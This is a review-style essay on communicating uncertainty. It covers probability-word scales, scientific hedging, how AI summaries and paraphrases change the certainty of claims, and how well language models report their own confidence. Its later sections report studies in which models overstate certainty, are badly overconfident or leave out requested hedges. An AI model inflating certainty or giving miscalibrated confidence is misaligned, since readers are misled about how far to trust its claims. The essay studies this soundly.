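| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
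| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one of the two sets of terms. Analysts who mix them must add a disclaimer, presumably so that readers won't look for a difference between "likely" and "probable".

Other organisations define the same words differently. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the American scale with the one that Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time, and found that the two scales defined every phrase differently. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% on the American scale and 15–20% on the British one, so the two ranges overlapped only at 20%.

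The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. These ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

### How far readers depart from the scales

Budescu, Broomell and Por (*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, 2009) asked 223 volunteers at an American university to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought it was meant to convey. Some got no guidance, some could click a button to see the IPCC's table of probability ranges, and others saw the range printed next to the word.

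When the IPCC's range wasn't printed, 53% of the estimates fell outside it. Most of the errors were towards the middle of the scale. The median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so "very" apparently made no difference to the typical reader. In a sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Printing the range cut the share of estimates outside it to 41% and lowered the medians to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The median for "very unlikely" was still above the IPCC's upper limit of 10%.

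Budescu and other colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and published the results in 2014. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range helped most with the extreme terms. The share of estimates inside the official range rose from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely", but only from 37% to 43% for "unlikely" and from 38% to 48% for "likely". Printing the range also made readers' interpretations of the terms more similar across languages. The comparison group could open the IPCC's table through a link, but did so only about one time in eight.

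Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test on the American intelligence scale. Their 924 participants, mostly Australians, read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. One group saw only the words. The second could click a link to the full table, the third could hover over the word to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

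Participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each statement, and the researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the hovering text and 66% with brackets.

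Part of the reason is that many people didn't look. Only 47% of those with the link ever clicked it, and on average they did so for two of the eight statements. Even among people who used the table at least once, the overlap was only 44%, and among those who used the hovering text it was 49%. These people chose to look, so they may have been more careful than the average participant, which makes the gap between them and the bracket group more notable.

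The three studies below all counted how many best estimates fell inside the official range.

| Study and scale | Words alone | Table available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu's group, 2012, IPCC | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Budescu's group, 2014, IPCC | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019, ICD 203 | 59% | 64% | 82% |

In all three, the printed range helped much more than the table, which in 2012 was no better than having no table. The large difference between the IPCC rows and the last row probably comes more from the scales than from the readers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people take "very likely" to mean 84% on average. This is inside the American band of 80–95% but below the IPCC's threshold of 90%. Much of the apparent misreading therefore comes from people giving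 the words their ordinary meaning.

The experiments are also biased towards the printed range, because a participant asked what the author meant by "likely (55–80%)" can copy the numbers. High agreement shows that readers noticed the definition, but not that they would remember it or act on it a page later. So 66% overlap is probably an upper estimate of how well a printed range works in ordinary reading.

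### Changing the definitions

If readers don't adopt the official definitions, an organisation could define its terms the way readers already understand them. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from the numbers that American participants gave for the four main IPCC terms, placing each boundary where people became more likely to use the next term. In one version, "very unlikely" covers 0–15%, "unlikely" 15–40%, "likely" 40–75% and "very likely" 75–100%. When they checked the new scale against British and Australian readers' interpretations of IPCC sentences, 40–50% of the estimates matched it, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's own scale.

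Some of this gain arises because it is easier to land in a band 25 points wide than in one 10 points wide. But under the new scale, writers would call an event with a 42% chance "likely", although it will probably not happen, and would use the same term for 76% and 99%. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the extremes for this reason. A climate scientist or an engineer often needs to separate a 1% risk from a 10% risk, and readers' everyday usage does little to distinguish them.

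Even when the band is well chosen, words carry suggestions that percentages lack. Kent noted in a footnote that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" sounds more negative than the writer intends, although the chart permits the word. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the IPCC's negative terms for unlikely outcomes may also lead readers to doubt the evidence behind a statement and to suspect that scientists disagree about it. A scientist who is very sure that an outcome has a 10% chance would then come across as unsure.

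The order of word and number also affects how readers understand a label. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues on the word "unlikely". When the word stood alone or came before the number, as in "unlikely [20% chance]", people tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant "never seen". When the number came first, as in "20% chance [unlikely]", their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one. Readers seem to give most weight to what comes first, so a label with both should probably start with the number.

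### Percentages instead of words

A simpler solution is to drop the words. The US Defense Intelligence Agency came close in 1976, when it tried percentages and source letters after Pentagon officials had complained for years about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters do.

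*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reconstructs the trial from the archives. From January, analysts put both a letter and a percentage on judgements in selected reports. When the trial ended, the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgements in one of its main series of reports. This continued until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years.

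Marchio found no definitive record of why it ended. The officials who had pushed for it left, including Wilson in 1977. A study that year interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence and found that most were content with "probably" and "likely", even though they knew that people understood the words differently. An analyst who had written the reports recalled that some colleagues lacked training and that the agency did not consistently track how often its judgements proved right. Others feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a calculation.

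Nobody seems to have tested whether readers understood the percentages, and none of this suggests that they misunderstood them. The survey is more worrying. Readers said that the numbers increased their confidence in the information and made briefings based on it more credible, yet the agency had no consistent record of whether "70%" judgements came true seven times in ten. The trial may have been an early case of false reassurance, although only 17% of those asked (128 people) answered, and they were probably the most interested.

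The best evidence for using numbers comes from a later experiment with NATO's scale, in which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" 60–90%. About 1,200 Canadians and Americans read a forecast about whether half of a group of threatened civilians would survive or die. Some saw only the word, some saw only the range, and others saw both. Most had seen the full scale moments earlier, but people who saw only the word still gave median estimates close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". The range alone conveyed the odds as well as the range with the word. The word "half" in the forecast may have prompted some answers of 50%, but people who saw only the word still did worse when the researchers excluded answers of 50%.

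Many practitioners still prefer not to use numbers. Ho and colleagues note that people find words more natural and worry that exact figures imply false precision. They also report, from research on the law, that numbers can expose errors of judgement and make people more accountable for them. It is understandable that practitioners want to avoid this, but readers have no reason to want the same.

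The worry about precision has a better basis, but a writer who thinks 70% is too exact can write 60–80%. In the 2009 experiment, volunteers who saw narrower ranges than the official ones gave ranges for "very likely" that spanned 11 points, compared with 23 for those who saw the official range. Budescu has since recommended that the IPCC print a range with every likelihood term and let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example to "Likely (65%–75%)".

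Analysts can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that promoted scores out of ten alongside its words for probability from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The staff resisted at first because they thought the numbers would look like scientific measurements. According to Barnes, who ran the trial, the staff got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to the judgements.

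In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece for the Cipher Brief, a former analyst calls the verbal ICD 203 scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and proposes four bands instead of seven. The analyst has sat through debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough for the customer. The analyst also objects that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

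The scale requires less precision than its boundaries, which fall on multiples of five, might suggest. The band for "likely" is 25 points wide, and an analyst only has to decide whether the chance falls within it. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, although people asked to choose their own terms produce only five or six. Fewer bands would be easier to use, but they would lose distinctions that some analysts can make.

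The same piece reports that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments its author wrote or edited used the official framework, although words such as "likely" were common. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a reader who looks up "likely" in the table will find a definition that the writer never consulted, and will take the word more precisely than the writer meant it.

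### Legends and definitions at the point of use

Many documents explain their claim labels in a legend at the top, but the experiments suggest that this does little to help readers understand words about likelihood. Readers seldom open a table that is one click away. The NATO experiment is closer to the case of a legend that every reader sees first. Most participants had just seen the scale, yet those given only words still hardly distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". Defining the word inside the sentence worked better in every test.

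A confidence label should therefore include a number, preferably the writer's own estimate for the claim rather than the word's standard range, as in "[70%, likely]". If a document prints "likely (55–80%)" after a dozen claims, some readers will think the writer worked out that range for each one, when it only defines the word. Adding a number takes little effort, especially when an AI drafts the text, but it is only worth including if the labeller can estimate it. An AI that picks "likely" because it sounds right will pick 70% for the same reason, and the percentage may make the guess more persuasive.

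These experiments didn't test provenance and checking labels, which have no numerical range to print. The nearest equivalent is a few words on what the label means for the specific claim. In the passage about the database index, "[inferred]" before the sentence on disk reads could become "[inferred from the timings; nobody counted disk reads]". It seems reasonable to expect the same advantage, since readers won't look up "inferred" any more often than "likely", and may do so less often because "inferred" seems to need no definition.

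## Hedges in scientific prose and what labels add to them

Scientists hedged doubtful claims long before anyone labeled them. Hedges are words or phrases, such as "may" or "suggests", that weaken the writer's commitment to a claim. If readers already understand hedges well, a research document may not need claim labels.

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" in the early 1970s for words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy". His examples were about categories. "A robin is sort of a bird" sounds false, because a robin simply is a bird, but "a penguin is sort of a bird" is close to true. "Sort of" describes how well penguins fit the category, and the speaker may be certain of the facts about penguins.

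Ken Hyland analysed biology articles for *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998) and described a wider range of uses. Scientists hedge to be accurate about how well a description fits ("roughly spherical") or how likely a claim is to be true ("possibly"). They also hedge to protect themselves, because an author who wrote "the data suggest" loses less face if the claim proves wrong. Finally, they hedge to leave readers room to disagree. "We propose" presents a claim as one view among several, which is prudent when the readers include the experts who will accept or reject it.

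One word can do all of this at once. Here is the inferred sentence from the passage about the database index in three versions:

> Bare: The gain comes from fewer disk reads.
>
> Hedged: The gain may come from fewer disk reads.
>
> Labelled: [inferred from the timings; nobody counted disk reads] The gain comes from fewer disk reads.

A writer who hedges an explanation with "may" might think it has only an even chance of being right, might be nearly certain but expect a hostile reviewer, or might be being polite to a colleague who favours another explanation. Readers should doubt the explanation if the writer does, but not because the writer is nervous or polite, and they can't tell from "may" alone which reason applies.

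The label states the basis for the claim separately. Whether "Nobody counted disk reads" is true doesn't depend on how nervous or polite the writer is, and the reader can see that counting them would settle the question. But the label omits how likely the explanation is. A hedge at least hints at this, so a label that replaces one should include a likelihood. The benefit comes from stating the basis, since a nervous writer can add "[unverified]" to every sentence as easily as "may".

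Hedges are also too common for their mere presence to mean much. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in articles from a range of journals, and found them in nearly every article in most fields. A smaller share of articles in *Electronics* and *Fractal and Fractional* contained them, possibly because mathematical results are certain and don't need hedges.

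### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

In an experiment published in 2008, Jakob Jensen tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as writers often worry it will. Jensen had already put a similar question to 910 people for a dissertation, *Simplifying Science* (2007). *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes the design of the later experiment. College students each read one of five news stories about cancer research, for example on whether lycopene can prevent prostate cancer. The stories contained many or few caveats, attributed either to the scientist who did the research or to an outsider. Students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy when the scientist admitted the limitations, but their ratings of expertise didn't change.

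Later results are mixed. When researchers repeated the experiment in shopping malls, caveats from the scientist improved the journalist's credibility but not the scientist's. *Conflicting Health-Related Scientific Evidence in News Reports* (Zhang, 2016) found no effect on the credibility of either. *The effects of lexical and discourse-based hedging in news stories* compared caveats with single-word hedges and found that neither significantly affected trust in cancer scientists. In a German experiment on long COVID, a scientist who hedged lost some trust, but this scientist had called the study's main figure "of limited significance", which is much stronger than an ordinary caveat. Gretton and Mastroianni conclude that, with some exceptions, caveats in health communication don't seem to reduce trust.

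They also describe evidence for Hyland's view that hedges protect the writer. In one experiment, people read that a COVID-19 vaccine had turned out less effective than a government representative had said. They lost less trust in the representative if the original message had admitted uncertainty. The choice of hedge can also matter. "Sort of," unlike "may," gave readers a worse impression of a writer, but only if they had weaker scientific reasoning.

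These studies mostly measured trust in people, but a caveat is meant to change what readers think of a claim. If admitting limitations makes a scientist seem more trustworthy, a weak study that openly lists its weaknesses might gain credit it doesn't deserve. Jensen's result is encouraging for honest writers, but it also suggests how labels could falsely reassure readers.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust in a number separately from trust in its source. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one text, an official report estimated that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some participants read only this, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or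 lower. The table gives the pooled effects as Cohen's d, the difference from the group that saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range barely reduced trust in the source, while the verbal statement reduced trust in both the number and its source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the figure slightly at most and did not affect trust in the source. A second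 study, with 2,309 people in the UK, found that a range had a similarly small effect on trust in forecasts. Ranges probably do better than words partly because readers can't tell from "somewhat higher or lower" how far the true number might be from the one given.

Preserving trust isn't always desirable, though. In another of the 2020 experiments, a news article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The true fall could have been close to zero or almost twice the reported figure, yet people who saw the range trusted the number about as much as people who saw only 116,000. Those who saw "±99,000" instead of the range trusted it about half a point less on a seven-point scale, although the two formats contain the same information. Some readers may have skimmed past the range.

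Readers seem to skim past short hedges. Adding "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make it seem detectably more uncertain. van der Bles and colleagues also tested 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website. Writing "an estimated 3.9%" again made no significant difference, while adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) and left trust unchanged.

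If readers treat claim labels the same way, they might overlook "[inferred]" as they overlook "estimated". "[unverified]" is more like the vague warning, and might make readers trust a sound claim less than they should. A label that specifies what is missing may avoid both problems, but these experiments didn't test one.

### Tone and error detection

Tone can also affect how closely people check a text. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 Americans one example of an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether an action was morally acceptable, with a picture and a short description of the situation. They left some explanations intact, removed a key step from others, and added a contradiction or an invented detail to the rest. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "it is evident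 that" in confident ones.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone significantly reduced reports of errors but had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Hedging raised the reporting rate by only 3.4 points over the neutral tone, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. These results suggest that confident wording discourages checking, but they are weak evidence that hedging encourages it.

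The percentages also seem to include explanations that had no error. They average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in an average of 58% of flawed explanations across the three error types (39% for a missing step, 69% for a contradiction and 66% for an invented detail). People also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact explanations, so some of the difference between tones could come from false alarms.

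The main limitation for claim labels is that the researchers hedged sound and flawed explanations alike, so readers could not use the hedges to locate errors. A label that appeared only on weak steps would be more useful, provided the AI can tell which steps are weak.

### What AI does to hedges when it rewrites

Even a well-chosen hedge helps only if it reaches the reader, and people increasingly read research through AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a conclusion: replacing a statement about particular participants with a generic one such as "parental warmth is protective", changing a past-tense result to the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

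ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, but 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them did. That number rose to 80 when Peters and Chin-Yee told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The three Claude models did much better, and none differed significantly from the originals in any of the main comparisons with abstracts. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts.

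These summaries lose mostly quantities and tenses, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied certainty directly, with newer models. In one example, an AI paraphrasing a radiology report changed the claim that lung disease might explain a feature of an X-ray to the claim that it does.

Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings or rewrote them as news, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5–64% of the findings, and news rewriting changed up to 75%. Three of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. When models reworked whole abstracts, they changed 15–25% of the claims, and increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by at least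 three to one. In medical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five in succession.

Larger models still had the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings when rewriting them as news. Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported helped, but about 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty, with increases and decreases now roughly equal. Some of these changes may be too subtle to matter, since human judges in a validation study often disagreed about which text sounded more certain.

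*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. The drop may be due to AI removing hedges, but these counts don't prove it.

Recent GPT models can also do the opposite and hedge too much. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked models to revise them to hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6-astra added 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that the source text didn't support, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Across all the paragraphs, it softened 38% of the original claims and retracted 8%. Two PhD students compared its rewrites with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected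 real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant.

The number of unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the prompt. The models added none when Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, and the most when the prompt mentioned concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. These added qualifications seem to serve the self-protective purpose Hyland described but do little for accuracy. A "may" in AI-edited prose can therefore depend on the prompt, and a reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell whether it does.

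### Whether labels survive better than hedges

The best argument against labels is that careful prose can convey the same information. "The gain probably comes from fewer disk reads, although nobody counted them" gives both the likelihood of the claim and its basis, and it is easier to read than a tagged sentence. The Uncertainty Label Protocol allows for this by making its tags optional in the published post. This seems right for a document that people read in its original form.

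The usual argument for labels is that they may survive rewriting, while qualifications in prose disappear. Human rewriting doesn't always remove these qualifications. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* found that news stories were much more likely to contain caveats when the press release did. But the evidence on AI rewriting makes it reasonable to worry that AI will remove them.

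The closest test of the reply concerns the notes that AI agents store as memory and compress to save space. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the source and certainty in brackets after the claim and one with them on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A model then compressed each claim, along with seven other notes, into 25 or 12 words. A model that saw only the compressed text judged whether the claim appeared as fact, appeared with its qualification, or was missing.

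With Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30% of cases with labelled lines and in 14% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and registered a prediction before testing them on Haiku, and the gap was again about 16 points.

This supports labels, but less clearly than it might seem. Full sentences such as "This came from sales. It is unconfirmed" survived about as well as labelled lines, with no difference that Kwon could detect. An inline tag such as "[inferred]" has the fixed wording of a label but sits in brackets, like the form that did worse. The advantage of labelled lines was also small when there was more room, and few people have to fit eight notes into 25 words.

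No published study seems to have tested whether AI summaries of research documents preserve inline tags better than hedges, though the claim is plausible.

A better argument for tags is that their loss is easier to detect. A program can list the tags in a draft and check whether each one is still there after a rewrite. Finding a missing "may" is harder, because the program has to recognise doubt in any wording, and Kwon's detector catches only about half of such losses. So a team that uses AI to revise its drafts could keep the tags while it works, check them after each revision, and remove them at the end if the sentences make the same distinctions.

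## Whether an AI can state its own confidence correctly

The third premise is that the labeller applies the labels correctly. For confidence labels, the labeller is often the model that drafted the text, so the premise depends on whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One difficulty is that there are several ways to get a confidence estimate from a model, and they can give different results for the same claim.

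### Three ways to get a confidence from a model

A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then choosing one. These probabilities are one way to estimate the model's confidence. Giving "Canberra" 98% as the next word after "The capital of Australia is" suggests more confidence than giving it 55%. The method works best for very short answers, because in a full sentence the probabilities also depend on phrasing. For example, a model may give a high probability to the claim that a database index saves time by reducing disk reads, but still split that probability between saying the saving "comes from", "is due to" or "results from" fewer reads. Users also can't see these probabilities in many commercial models.

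Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match. This works with any model, but it takes several times as much computation, and if the answers are longer than a name or a number, a second program has to check whether they mean the same thing.

The simplest way to find out how confident an AI is in an answer is to ask it, for example for a percentage after each answer. People do this when they tell an AI to tag its own claims. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that the resulting figure may reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's real uncertainty. They tested 24 methods of estimating uncertainty that need no access to a model's internals, on four models and four sets of questions. No method was best everywhere, though methods that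 combined several signals did well under most conditions.

Researchers also disagree about whether asking a model for its confidence is more reliable than reading its word probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review which found that stated confidence is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. *DualStake* (2026), which is about training research agents to report their confidence, cites studies in which stated confidence was often better calibrated than word probabilities. It also notes that training a model to follow instructions can distort those probabilities. Both findings may be correct for the models studied.

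*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a model for its confidence with measuring agreement between answers. It tested both methods on the same 99 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of confidence | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek calibration error | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet calibration error |
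|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Stated afterwards, in a second request | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

Asking for a confidence figure along with the answer worked well for both models. Checking whether three further answers agreed with the original was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

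The confidence scores also depended on how the request was worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request without changing its meaning, for example by asking for the probability that an answer was wrong instead of right. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4–9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a document flags every claim below 80%, the wording of the instruction could determine whether several claims in every hundred are flagged.

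### Why a number on request can differ from the prose

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that models tend to favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, so they hedge little in ordinary prose. When asked to rate its confidence in a claim, a model generates the rating as more text, which may follow the usual pattern of confidence ratings more closely than it follows the evidence. In a 2023 study described in the same paper, models gave their explanations an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

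*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared confidence stated in words and in numbers, using short logic stories and one small model, Qwen3-4B. In a typical story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one, so the model should conclude that the pencil might be in the blue box. In 300 stories with uncertain answers like this one, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

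The researchers then looked inside the model for the cause. It seemed to express certainty by default, while a small group of internal features produced words like "might" when the story warranted them. Strengthening twenty of these features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences but only one of 241 wrongly certain scores, so what produced "might" in the sentences had almost no influence on the scores.

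The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to larger models. Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning step by step, and the researchers note that such reasoning can reduce overconfidence. The model also had to give its score before writing any answer, and the researchers counted only a 5 as certain. Still, the result is awkward for confidence labels, because readers understand percentages better than words, and here the model expressed its uncertainty much better in words.

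### Wrong level, poor discrimination and missing labels

An AI's confidence labels can fail in three ways that need different remedies. The level can be wrong, for example if only 70% of the claims labelled 90% are true. Anyone with enough checked claims can correct this by relabelling 90% as 70%. The labels can also do a poor job of separating true claims from false ones. Relabelling can't fix this, because true and false claims that share a label would still share one. Finally, a label can be missing, in which case there is nothing to correct.

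The closest test of claim labels in running text is an audit by Meyer and colleagues. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave each claim a confidence score. Another model compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the scores, and the researchers inspected every claim it marked as contradicted. Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other twelve. Mean confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones.

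About 94% of the 88 claims that Wikipedia could settle were true, against a mean confidence of 91%, so the overall level was about right. The labels also separated true claims from false ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88. Mean confidence in the false claims was still high, at 83%, only nine points below that in the true ones. But four of the five false claims had a confidence below 90%, so a reader who checked every claim below that level would have caught them. Five false claims are far too few to rely on, though, and the comparison leaves out the twelve claims that Wikipedia couldn't settle, where a reader may need a label most.

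Results are much worse on a task that models find hard. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions about images from life-science laboratories, such as gel blots and plots of cell counts. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, with 4 defined as "likely correct". Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 gave a 4 or 5 to more than 96% of their answers, so their ratings were useless for choosing what to check. The other seven models' ratings were somewhat informative, since answers rated 4 or 5 were 6–20 points more accurate than the rest. But all nine models were badly overconfident, with at most 30% of any model's answers rated 4 or 5 being correct.

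The models in this test had to answer from a single look at each image. Some did far better with software for cropping and measuring, and the best reached 66% accuracy overall. But Lau and colleagues report confidence ratings only for the runs without that software.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) shows the missing-label failure most clearly. Its system answers questions from a supplied set of facts, with some missing or deliberately wrong, and adds a hedged statement from the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often these hedged statements were correct for two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

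| Wording | Qwen answers | Qwen correct | Llama answers | Llama correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or similar | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or similar | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure" or similar | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy fell as the hedges grew stronger. But Qwen wrote no hedge word in 67% of its answers, and Llama in 29%, although the instructions asked for one. These unmarked answers were less accurate than the ones marked "I am confident", even though a reader might take them as the most certain.

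The models didn't choose their hedges by self-assessment either. A small, separately trained network scored each fact that the model recalled, and the model had to match its wording to the scores. The network's inputs included the model's answer when asked whether the fact was correct, and how many of six attempts had produced the same fact. For Qwen, the network separated true facts from false ones with an AUROC of 0.82–0.84, compared with 0.60–0.65 for the model's answer alone. This is good evidence that a second program can label a model's claims better than the model can, but weak evidence that a model can label its own.

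Models may also use hedges consistently but with their own meanings. If a model writes "perhaps" only when it is nearly sure, a reader could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan tested this in May 2026, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They sampled further answers to each question and measured how many contradicted each sentence in the original answer. Fewer contradictions meant higher internal confidence in that sentence. They then averaged the confidence of all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge to get the hedge's meaning for that model.

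These meanings matched the internal confidence fairly well on new questions of the same kind, with an average error of 8 to 16 points. On a different kind of question, the error was 12 to 29 points. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "I think" or "probably". Because the measure is based on agreement, a misconception that a model repeats every time counts as high confidence.

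### Why results on short questions may not carry over to reports

Most of the good results above come from short questions with known answers, and a research report differs from these in several ways. First, its claims are harder to score. In the biography audit, the judging model marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts, leaving 5. Biographies are also an easy case because encyclopedia articles cover the same facts, whereas often nobody has yet established whether the claims in a new research report are true.

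What counts as a single claim is also unclear. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that splits an answer into self-contained claims of up to 15 words, has an auxiliary checker score each one, and adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy. Separate scores are better than one score for the whole answer, which can average over solid sentences and very weak ones. A well-calibrated score of 0.85 on one claim means that claim has about a 15% chance of being wrong. But splitting a text can hide how its claims depend on each other.

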